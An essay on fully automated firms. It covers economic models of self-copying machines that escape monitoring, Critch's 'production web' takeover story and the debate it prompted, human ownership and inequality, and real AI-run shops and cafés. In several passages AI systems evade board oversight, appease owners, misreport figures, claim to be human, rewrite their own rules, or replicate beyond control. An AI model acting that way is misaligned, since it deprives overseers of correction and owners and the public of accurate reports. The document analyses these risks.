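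Their main result covers the cases in between. Before buying a machine, people see a noisy signal of how many copies its maker produced. The signal is never off by more than some amount a, so anything within a of 1 is consistent with an honest machine. Even if owners destroy all machines whose signal is too high, the number of a mutant's surviving copies is

h × probability that the signal looks normal

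A mutant that makes far too many copies usually gets caught, but one that makes slightly too many almost never does. Suppose that a is 0.1 and that errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A mutant that makes 1.05 copies looks suspicious 12.5 percent of the time, so an average of 0.92 copies survive and its line dies out. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies looks suspicious only 0.5 percent of the time, so about 1.005 copies survive and its line grows. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless the signal is perfect, some mutant can always escape detection often enough to spread, so the machine-only economy is again the only stable one.

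An economy with no human consumption may take a long time to arrive, even if it is the only stable outcome. In the example, the successful mutant needs about 140 generations to double its numbers. That is nearly 12 years if a generation lasts a month, and 700 years if it lasts five years. The proof also does not show how the economy would get from the first mutants to that outcome, or allow for people noticing that they are going hungry and responding together.

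The result also depends on the assumption that large errors in the signal are rare. If instead all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely and larger ones never happened, the mutant that makes 1.01 copies would look suspicious 5 percent of the time. If owners destroyed whatever looked suspicious, only 0.96 of its copies would survive on average, and its line would die out. So better monitoring can work if its errors have a sharp enough limit, but errors in real measurements of performance seldom do.

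A writer at the economics blog Marginal Revolution suggested other changes to Ely and Szentes' model. If costs rise as production expands, machines that do little except copy themselves would spread less easily. People might also offer the machines better contracts instead of only destroying the mutants they catch, though this would help only if the machines want something people can offer. Mutants might also multiply by harming other machines instead of people.

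A firm could also defend against copying errors more simply, by building every machine from a stored master copy and verifying it with the checksums that Freitas and Merkle proposed. This would stop the mutants that Ely and Szentes have in mind without the firm having to understand the software. The defence fails when firms alter their descendants on purpose, as Tern altered Plover, because each descendant then has new software, and a checksum cannot show whether that descendant will make slightly too many copies of itself. Ely and Szentes's model is therefore more worrying for automated firms as an account of redesign than of random mistakes.

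Hadfield and Koh call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The failure is unusual because the model has no monopolies and people own everything of value. The market fails because buyers, like Plover's customers, cannot see exactly what they are buying.

### Would such an economy be worth anything?

Alexander called the ascended economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". He compared it to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use them to conquer territory with more resources. Moravec, by contrast, saw the machines that would outgrow people as humanity's children.

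Alexander and Moravec were describing somewhat different things. Alexander's companies have lost every purpose except growth, and he never suggests that anyone in them enjoys it. Moravec's machines plan their own development, keep to constitutions and care about their reputations. Alexander's word "pointless" would be hard to defend if a machine economy contained minds that could enjoy their lives, but without such minds it is difficult to see what Moravec would have to be proud of. The economy's growth would not show whether it had such minds, because a machine can absorb resources without being conscious, as Korinek noted.

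They also differ over how much freedom competition would leave. Graeme doubted that machines clever enough to run the world would have no better idea than endless production. Some might well have better ideas. A firm that spends 5 percent of its income on music or mathematics falls behind only slowly, so competition would leave room for such things for a long time. But it would not make firms want them, so machines would probably have to get those wants from the people who designed the first machines.

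Alexander also imagined a less bleak outcome, in which the economy still serves people but has grown far beyond anything they need. In this future, the super-rich, who already buy water from particular glaciers, buy it from glaciers on Pluto. That would be wasteful, but people would still be consuming what the economy produced.

If Moravec is right, though, and the machines have rich lives of their own, a future full of them might be good, and better than an empty universe. That wouldn't mean people should accept being displaced by them, because people can be proud of their successors and still object to losing what they have while they are alive.

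## Would human ownership keep the profits flowing to people?

In Korinek's model, full automation left people relying almost entirely on what they own. Ownership is also the usual answer to fears about automated firms. Tern has no human staff and may one day have few human customers, but Ines owns it. If every automated firm had a human owner, people would still collect the profits however much the firms traded among themselves. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues against relying on this. It describes the hope that humanity becomes a "rentier class" that contributes little and lives off an AI economy, and grants that this may be close to the best outcome people could get.

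Human ownership could fail to keep profits flowing to people if firms stop acting for their owners. Even if every firm serves its owners faithfully, most people could receive little of the profit because they own very little.

### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web" in which firms stop acting for their owners. It begins with software that studies a company's cash flows, messages and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find they can let the software run the staff directly, and in some companies it replaces the chief executive. Companies that keep making decisions at human speed fall behind.

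The most automated companies can negotiate faster than others, so they trade more and more with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can soon operate without outside input. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Each company roughly aims to produce as much as possible, but its real aims are encoded in parameters that nobody can read, left over from the training that made the early software good at business.

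For a while people do very well, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. The companies find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors little to examine. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts don't help, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for necessities and cannot shut them down. The companies, which no longer need to please anybody, gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

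Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, which takes about two years, automated organisations give people free houses, and give some homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from seeking regulation. The organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out.

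All the versions end the same way because if one company slows down, its rivals take its business and the overall trend continues. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. He therefore doubts that repairing or closing individual companies would be enough, and also wants ways to reduce the competitive pressure.

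The owners play a strangely small part in all this. Their boards worry, but no shareholder ever asks for a dividend and is refused.

### Where would loyalty to shareholders go?

Christiano based his objection on this gap. Suppose Tern's AI wants what Ines wants. It will automate everything, trade with other automated firms and reinvest most of its profit, because that makes Ines richer. From outside, it will look like a member of the production web. But whenever Ines wants her money, Tern will pay her. Competition explains why firms produce and save so much, but it does not determine what happens to the proceeds. People also produce and save a great deal under competitive pressure, and Christiano thought most of what they make ultimately becomes something people want.

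The story's ending is even harder to explain if the firms are loyal. An AI that can secure electricity for its machines can also recognize that its owner needs clean air and secure that for her. If it foresaw a disaster that it could not prevent alone, it would tell her. The story can end as it does only if some system holding resources for a person neither uses them for that person nor returns them. Christiano concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

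Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives a number with 43 zeros after the decimal point before any other digit. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to errors that nobody corrects. As with the hundred layers of suppliers, someone who can see the errors and object to them can stop them from building up.

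Critch did suggest why owners might stop objecting. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. The board accepts this, so the AI escapes supervision by following instructions. Every board would prefer that all companies kept their meetings, but no board wants to be the only one that does, and Critch thought antitrust law made it harder for boards to agree to keep them.

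Christiano still called such a system misaligned. A system that keeps the board content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants has failed in just the way that alignment research is meant to prevent, and so has one that returns your property only if you check on it every day. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the two men were imagining different kinds of check. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the checks are missing largely because of competition. If a check took a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned from the start.

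A further participant proposed a case that makes the disagreement more exact. Two firms are run by AI systems that mostly care about people but also like control for its own sake:

value to the AI = 0.9 × human welfare + 0.1 × resources it controls

In an invented example, two firms are each run by an AI that scores outcomes with a weight of 0.9 on human welfare and 0.1 on its own firm's resources. Each firm can seize 20 units of resources from the other, which lowers human welfare by 2 units. Seizing adds 2 to an AI's score for the resources and subtracts 1.8 for the lost welfare, so each AI does it regardless of what the other does. The two seizures cancel out, but human welfare falls by 4 units, and each AI's score falls by 3.6. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, seizing would add 1 and subtract 1.9, so neither AI would do it.

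This example partly supports both men. Two firms that are 90 percent aligned do harm that neither wants, as Critch feared, and slightly better alignment prevents it, as Christiano would expect. A binding agreement between the firms would also prevent it, even with the original weights. The participant who proposed the case doubted that powerful systems would fail to reach one, since a firm that bargains badly will also be bad at acquiring resources. Critch expected firms to bargain well over simple aims such as producing more, but badly over complicated ones such as protecting human values.

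### Do simple aims beat complicated ones?

Critch also thought that a firm with the simple aim of acquiring more resources tends to beat one with a more specific aim, such as helping people have good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that, by his savings calculation, thriftier rivals pull ahead only slowly, and that taxes usually move far more from high savers to low savers than those rivals would gain.

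Critch accepted that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could be an advantage early on. In his example, two countries both want to preserve human values, and their AI systems always do what their owners tell them. One country develops a business culture more focused on efficiency, too gradually to alarm either country's leaders. Its automated companies make it more productive, and the other country has to permit the same culture to keep up.

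Christiano asked why the efficient culture would be more productive, since people who care about human flourishing can also automate their companies, invest nearly everything now and spend it later. Critch answered that these people would often invest by copying the efficient culture's companies or buying into them, which would spread that culture further. This might widen an existing lead, but Critch's answer doesn't explain why the efficient culture would be ahead to begin with.

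He also drew on an idea from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with a single shared aim cooperate better than groups with mixed aims. Christiano applied this to a hypothetical case of American and Chinese widget makers. To win by cooperating, the American firms would have to share their methods freely with the Chinese firms. A firm that did so would earn less than one that sold its methods, so selection would work against it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms that are loyal to their shareholders would make the same deal, so the deal gives disloyal firms no advantage.

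Christiano is more convincing in this part of the exchange. Critch never identifies an advantage a firm gains by no longer wanting to pay its owners that a patient, loyal firm could not match. Critch's argument about board meetings is stronger, because supervision takes time whether or not the AI is loyal, and firms without it are faster.

Carl Shulman, who also took part, thought governments would intervene before the story reached its end. The leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than human extinction, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. Governments with honest AI advisers would also know what was coming. He conceded that this could change if AI enabled small firms or countries to match the great powers. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this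 century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single system. These were personal estimates from 2021, both well below his estimates from three years earlier.

### When the share price rises and the shareholder loses

Christiano assumes that firms start out aiming to benefit their shareholders. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that firms have this aim even today. Firms are widely believed to maximise share value, which he considered very different from benefiting shareholders.

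A company can increase the value of its shares by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, even when the harm to her health outweighs the gain on her shares.

A company can make its customers dependent on it and then exploit them. A shareholder who is also a customer may lose more to higher prices than she gains in dividends.

In the third example, an investor owns shares in two competing companies, as most people with a diversified portfolio do. Suppose she owns 1 percent of each, and one company adds $10 million to its value by destroying the other, which was worth $50 million. She gains $100,000 and loses $500,000, so she is worse off even though the winning company's managers did their job.

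Drexler thought that confusing share value with the good of shareholders was potentially lethal, because it makes people complacent about what companies do. The confusion would also be easy to build into an automated firm. Tern can ask its one owner what she wants, but a million owners will disagree about nearly everything except wanting the share price to rise, which is a number that a training process can use. This seems a more plausible way for a simple aim to displace a complicated one than anything in Critch's story of the two countries, because it requires only that the wrong aim be easier to write down, not that anyone outcompete anyone else.

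Drexler's examples involve people who own shares. A firm could correct all three faults and weigh its owners' health and other investments as carefully as they would, yet still have no reason to avoid poisoning a town where none of them lives. If Christiano is right, loyal firms protect their owners, but they protect everyone only if everyone is an owner or the owners care about other people.

### Owners who know almost nothing

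Employees often pursue their own ends instead of their employer's, which economists call a principal-agent problem. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects this problem to disappear inside automated firms, since copies of a single AI manager would all follow the same plan. But in a footnote, he expects it to get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers will know everything about the firm while the shareholders will still know "roughly nothing".

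The gap could become very wide. Patel imagines a central AI that learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies have handled. It could simulate years of market competition before making a decision, and he thinks running such a system might be worth $100 billion a year to Google. The copies would pass knowledge to one another in their internal numerical form, so directors would have no memos to read. According to another footnote, firms may prefer to keep messages in separate symbols because this forces the systems to compress information into useful insights, but those symbols would not have to resemble any human language.

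The owner's ignorance also weakens the test in Christiano's argument, which is whether the firm pays when its owner asks. Suppose Ines asks for a larger dividend, and Tern replies that it has an unusually good investment and she will be much richer if she waits a year. This may be true every year. She cannot easily distinguish a firm that always has a good reason to wait from one that will never pay. She could hire another AI to examine Tern's plans, but it would have to be loyal to her and clever enough to understand them, even though Tern may spend far more on computing than she can. Insisting on the cash would be a cruder but more reliable test, though she would lose some growth if Tern was telling the truth.

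People may also fail to own the firms that matter. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), which Patel wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, reports that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. One reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in secret technology, which small investors cannot judge. AI might reverse this trend by making such technology easier to price or small savings easier to pool. A reader who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about people losing influence, thought Trammell and Patel were still too optimistic about human owners. He expected rapid change to create new kinds of capital, AI systems to know best which kinds are valuable, and the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

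Descendant firms could have a similar effect. Ines automatically has a stake in Plover because Tern owns it. But suppose an automated fund had put up half the money for Plover and for each later generation. Ines would own half of the first descendant and about 3 percent of the fifth. She might be richer than ever, since the fifth could be an enormous company, but she would no longer control it.

### Richer, with less land

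Suppose now that firms do pay people, but that people's share of all income falls from 60 percent to 6 percent while output grows 1,000-fold. This could happen only if some firms retained their earnings indefinitely or had owners that were not people. People might create some of these owners themselves. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and family trusts committed to spending slowly. American foundations must generally spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but one that earned 30 percent could do so and still grow quickly.

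People's income would still rise enormously:

1,000 × 6 ÷ 60 = 100

A household that had $60,000 a year would have $6 million, and could buy 100 times as much of anything whose price had not changed. But suppose the price of land rises in step with output, so that a plot that used to cost $6,000 a year to rent now costs $6 million. The household could once have rented ten such plots with its whole income, and now it can rent only one. If it used to spend a tenth of its income on land, it would have to spend all of it to keep the same plot, and if it used to spend 15 percent, it would have to move unless it owned the land.

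Land rents could rise about as much as output, even though land is cheap today. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and that most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. The owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of the world's income. But if output grows 1,000-fold and they keep that share, they will receive 1,000 times as much, and since the amount of land is fixed, the average rent of an acre will rise about as much. The household in the example, whose income rises 100-fold, keeps up only if the share of income going to land falls tenfold. Such a fall is conceivable, since the share was much larger in the distant past. But Trammell and Patel presume that it will eventually rise towards 100 percent, when solar panels and robot factories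 fill the world.

Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz examined how machines and people would compete for such resources. If every input to production can be reproduced, machine labour need not hurt workers. Firms build more equipment as machines join the workforce, so each human worker has as much equipment as before and may earn the same wage, even though workers' share of total income falls towards zero. If production also needs something fixed, as in Korinek's example of shared land, real wages fall and the landowners collect the gains. Workers can lose even if production uses no land, because they need land for housing. Rich owners could occupy the city centre, leaving workers with cheaper houses and longer commutes.

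Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to benefit from cheap goods at first, while machines mostly use materials such as silicon, for which people have little direct use. Later, they expect machines to multiply until they also compete with people for land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anybody starving, because many couples would feel unable to afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

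People who already own land would be safe as long as they kept it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect many of them to sell, because machines may be more patient than people and able to pay more. An owner who invested the money wisely might do just as well, but one who spent it would leave her children to rent at the new prices. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest it may be necessary to limit people's right to sell land to machines, creating a kind of human reservation, and to give people permanent rights to a supply of energy.

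All of this assumes that machines respect human property. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, complains that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and this is the one that most needs stating here. Korinek and Stiglitz note that owners have not always been the most intelligent members of society, and that people could threaten to switch the machines off. But if the gap in intelligence grew too wide, people might be no more able to enforce their rights against machines than a two-year-old is against adults.

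A small share of income also gives people little influence, even if it buys them a comfortable life. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this "relative disempowerment". People keep their wealth in absolute terms, but AI systems control more and more of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. In the example, people would go from directing 60 percent of spending to 6 percent, and firms would design most of their products for other buyers. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends.

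### People without shares

People with no ownership share gain nothing from growth. According to Trammell and Patel, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022, and about a quarter had no wealth or were in debt. The richest 1 percent of households held 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, the next 40 percent held 6 percent, and the poorer half held 1 percent.

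In a country of 100 people with a total income of $10 million, the average income would be $100,000. If all of it came from shares held in those proportions, the richest person would receive $5.4 million. The next nine would average about $433,000 each, the next forty $15,000, and the remaining fifty $2,000, with many of them getting nothing. If output then grew 1,000-fold, the forty people in the middle would average $15 million each. People without shares would still have only what they could earn, borrow or be given.

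People without shares might still earn something. Trammell and Patel say that people may still work in the world they describe, possibly for very high wages, and wages don't change in Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest case. But wages would be a shrinking part of total income, and anything in fixed supply would go to people with shares.

Many people who have some wealth hold it in the wrong form. Homes and other property make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy, because it can't help make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want to live in it. Poor countries have a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this stops helping once machines can run without workers. Owning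 natural resources would not close the gap, because resources earn only a small share of the world's income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

The gap between owners would probably widen too. Large investors can afford better advice and get into private firms early. A fortune that earns 10 percent a year grows 117-fold in 50 years, while savings that earn 8 percent grow 47-fold. A poor person with a good idea can sometimes overtake an heir by founding a company, but not when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that the heirs own. Trammell and Patel expect the people who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk to end up with nearly everything. This is the same kind of selection for accumulation that Pueyo expected among firms.

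Other economists dispute parts of this. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates the prediction that labour's share of income will go to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. A country where everyone owned the same number of shares, for example, could have no labour income and no inequality. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition for what they call capital dominance, where all national income goes to the owners of capital, so automating every task does not guarantee that outcome. The evidence so far is also inconclusive. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes research that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and firms' mark-ups, and reports mixed evidence on whether AI is already displacing workers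 across the whole economy.

If capital's share approaches 100 percent, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that differences in skill stop mattering and incomes become as unequal as capital ownership. It compares giving everyone capital with taxing capital and sharing out the money. In theory, both produce the same distribution of after-tax income, but owners could keep more by evading the tax, and they would have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits.

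Giving people shares avoids that conflict, but only while they keep the shares. Someone who sells her shares in today's economy can work and save to buy more, but in an automated economy she probably never could, and neither could her children. A single gift of shares might therefore protect one generation and leave the next with nothing.

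## How close are AI systems to running and founding businesses?

Tern is an invention, but since 2025 several companies have put AI systems in charge of small real businesses. Their results bear on the first two premises, that firms will become fully automated and that automated firms will found descendants. To do what Tern did in its first two years, a firm needs six abilities:

- earning more than it costs to run, including rent, wages and computing power
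- holding money and deciding how to spend it
- making contracts with customers, suppliers and landlords
- copying its own systems onto other computers
- founding a descendant and paying for it
- altering the descendant's design, as Tern did with Plover

A bare profit is not enough to start a growing lineage. Unless outside investors help, each firm has to earn the price of more than one descendant, on average, before it closes. If a firm spends all its cash on descendants,

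descendants per firm = cash generated per month × months in business ÷ cost of founding one

If a firm generates $500 a month for 20 months before closing, it can found two descendants at $5,000 each, and the number of firms doubles with every generation. If a descendant costs $20,000, it takes the money from two such firms to found one, and the line dies out.

### Claude's vending machines

Early in 2025, a San Francisco start-up called Andon Labs put a vending machine in the office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Claude-based agent named Claudius ran the business. Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*: it was to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to The Decoder, Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs handled the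 physical stock. The business lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point, Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, showed it what it had paid for each item, and let it research suppliers in a web browser. By December, hardly any weeks ended in a loss. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. Its prices and delivery estimates went up but became realistic.

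Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and understated the remaining gap by about $64. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. This is a problem for Patel's idea of a firm that fills every job with copies of its best workers, because a copied manager may miss the same mistakes that a copied worker makes.

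People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and checked every purchase, because Claudius could not pay for anything by itself. They also stopped two bad contracts. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire an employee who had reported shoplifting to work as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

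Agents can make simpler bargains without such help. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that Claude agents negotiated 186 sales among 69 Anthropic employees on a classified-ads marketplace in April 2026, without human intervention at any stage. The goods were worth about $4,000 in total, or roughly $22 per sale.

It is hard to tell how profitable the vending business was, because Anthropic reports profits but does not say whether the business paid for its computing power or for the hours people spent helping it. Its customers were also unusual. Most worked for Anthropic, which thinks it helped that they eventually tired of pressing for discounts. But when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got their own machine, they talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

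By the end of 2025, the business had machines in New York and London as well as San Francisco. People at Anthropic decided to add the new machines because employees elsewhere felt left out, just as people decide when a burger chain opens a new branch.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then moved on to businesses with rent and staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, another agent built on Claude. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells snacks, candles, games and books. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose two clerks. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicts a profit within three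 months, which the founders call unlikely.

The founders were right. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports an early loss of about $13,000. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes, and the shop's revenue was far below even the cost of running the AI.

The full loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall over five months. That fall averages $8,000 a month, and rent alone is $7,500. Only $500 a month would be left for the clerks' wages, even if sales had covered everything else, and they did not cover computing. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some of the shop's bills separately. It can afford to because it makes its money testing AI systems for their developers. The company may keep a failing shop open for what it learns from running it, so the shop's survival is weak evidence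 that it is a viable business.

Sources also disagree about how much Luna decides. Petersson said that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon's staff approve significant purchases. Andon obtained the permits and, according to Fortune (2026), formally employs the clerks. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost feels he runs the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He ignores some of Luna's requests because carrying them out would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. Still, he called Luna a decent manager. In August, Luna dismissed a worker for lateness and for charging snacks to the shop's card.

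Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, had more freedom in running the café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn, secured a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists what it then bought for a café with a handful of staff, including 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These mistakes are fairly good evidence that Mona did the ordering itself, since a person who checked the orders would have stopped the eggs.

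An Andon employee blamed the repeat orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. A firm that loses track of what it bought last week would have little experience to pass on to a descendant, even if it copied its files exactly. Better records might fix this, as they did for Claudius.

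Accounts of the café's finances differ. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) cites a screen in the café showing that its balance fell from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) in mid-March to 18,486 kronor less than three months later. The Associated Press put the budget at $21,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports $5,700 in sales since the café opened in mid-April, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. Some of the spending went on one-time setup costs. But the balance fell by another 715 kronor on the day Nextgov visited, and at that rate the remaining money would have lasted 26 days. The café was still operating in September, so either its losses shrank very quickly or, more likely, somebody put in more money.

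Both businesses also attract people who come to see the AI. *On Running a Real Business*, an essay in Luna's name written 13 days after the shop opened, admits that curiosity brings in some customers but will not sustain the shop through a three-year lease. Early sales may therefore be higher than an ordinary AI-run shop could expect, and a second or third such shop in the same city would not benefit from the same curiosity.

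### Pion

On 14 September 2026, Andon Labs offered outsiders Pion, the software behind these experiments. A person sets the general direction, and an agent called Andonos distributes the work among other agents. These agents have email, a telephone, a browser, a secure computer and access to a bank account. The person can intervene at any level but doesn't have to. Andon had already used Pion for more than a year to run its own vending machines, radio stations, shop and café. According to the Russian news report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), the projects run on Pion still lose money.

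Andon's launch statement is more encouraging about the vending machines, saying that the best models could run them at a profit by late 2025. It reports that the shop and café lost money at first because of rent and wages, and that newer models have since run them better, though it describes the improvement only as qualitative. Both accounts may be accurate, since a small profit on office snacks would cover little of a shop's rent.

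Andon began by testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and it worried most about their ability to gather resources by running businesses. It thinks autonomous businesses under human control would make goods much cheaper, but that a misaligned AI could use one to collect money for its own aims. It says it is opening Pion so that more people can find out what AI agents can do when they run businesses, and that its first priority is automated monitoring.

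Pion could produce many AI-run businesses quickly, because every customer will start from the same software. Customers would still choose which businesses to start, fund and close, so the businesses would be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. However, customers may well base those choices only on how much money a business makes.

### Businesses bought for an AI to run

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, avoids having to find a new business's first customers by buying businesses that already have some. In July 2026, it planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double that business's revenue in six months (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

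By November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that a network of agents called Steve-001 runs them, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 percent. Another's was still 3 percent below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third business was too new to judge.

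Skyfall measured all this itself and gave the figures to the press before the launch. The figures cover only revenue, so they do not show whether any of the businesses generates cash. If the successful one used to take in $10,000 a month, it now takes in $22,770. But if Skyfall achieved this by raising advertising spending from $1,000 to $15,000 a month, the business generates $1,230 less cash a month than before.

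Even a rise in profit would not by itself show that the new manager was skilled. The business may have been growing before the sale, or an owner who wanted to hand it over may have neglected it, so that any attentive manager could improve it. A useful test would compare it with similar businesses that human managers took over at the same time with the same budget. Three businesses are also too few to separate skill from luck, especially when one has hardly started.

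The detail most relevant to evolution comes from a routine website update. Two of Steve's agents kept passing the job back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when others disagree. Tern redesigned Plover in a similar way, except that Tern changed a descendant and Steve changed itself. If Skyfall uses the new rule in the next business it buys, the change will have spread without any firm reproducing.

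Buying companies could be a faster way to multiply than founding them, because a business that Steve takes over, unlike Plover, already has customers and a reputation. But buying a company costs much more than copying files, and for now Skyfall's investors and managers decide when to do it.

### Software that pays for its own copies

People designed self-funding software long before a program could run a shop. In the early 2010s, Gregory Maxwell, a developer of the digital currency Bitcoin, described StorJ, a program that would store files in exchange for bitcoins and use the money to rent its server. Once it had saved enough, it would rent another server and start a copy of itself there. Each copy would set prices according to its own costs, so the efficient ones would win customers and make more copies. Maxwell realised that such a simple program could not find new servers by itself, so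 it would invite people to propose one and pay for the new copy. It would then test that the copy worked and repay these investors out of later profits.

Mike Hearn, another Bitcoin developer, suggested a self-owning car in 2013. This driverless taxi would pay for its own fuel and repairs out of its fares, and since it had no owner to support, it could charge passengers very little. Cars with money to spare would help pay for new ones. But a car that charges only what it costs to run has nothing left for new ones. If some cars charged slightly more and passengers didn't mind, those cars would pay for most of the next generation.

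On paper, StorJ had nearly all the abilities on the list. It needed no bank, since a program can control bitcoins directly, and it hired people for the one job that required judgment. Maxwell's program and Hearn's car remained designs, but language models could now do much of what Maxwell wanted people to do. Some writers on AI agents therefore think that the agents are bound to evolve eventually. An agent that earns more than it spends can keep itself running and use the surplus to pay for a copy. It can also write down what it has learned, such as how to avoid repeating the same steps when a program fails, and give those notes to the copy. Agents with useful notes would earn more and leave more descendants, even if nobody trained a better model.

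This argument is sound about what is possible, but several obstacles remain. If one agent can earn money by writing websites, anyone can start a thousand like it, and the price of a website will fall towards the cost of the computing. Supporters of the argument expect this too, and think that some lineages would die out while others found new trades. That is plausible, but each new trade would have to earn enough to cover the failed attempts to find one. The notes might also do harm, since a rule that helps with one customer can be wrong for the next. Most agents rent their models from a few companies, which could close all of a lineage's accounts on the same day. Agents that ran on models anyone can download would be harder to stop, provided they could find somebody willing to rent them a computer.

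A lineage needs only one founder who gives an agent some money, tells it to make copies of itself and leaves it alone. Somebody will probably do this out of curiosity, even though most owners will presumably want to keep an agent's earnings and have no reason to let it spend them on copies.

Several companies already advertise AI agents that run businesses. NanoCorp's page on the website of Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor, offers an autonomous company from a single prompt, run by an agent that tries to maximise revenue and avoid bankruptcy. Y Combinator also lists Locus Founder, an agent that runs a business on its owner's behalf and takes payments into a digital wallet. Its makers say they built it because customers saw no point in giving money to an agent that couldn't earn any back.

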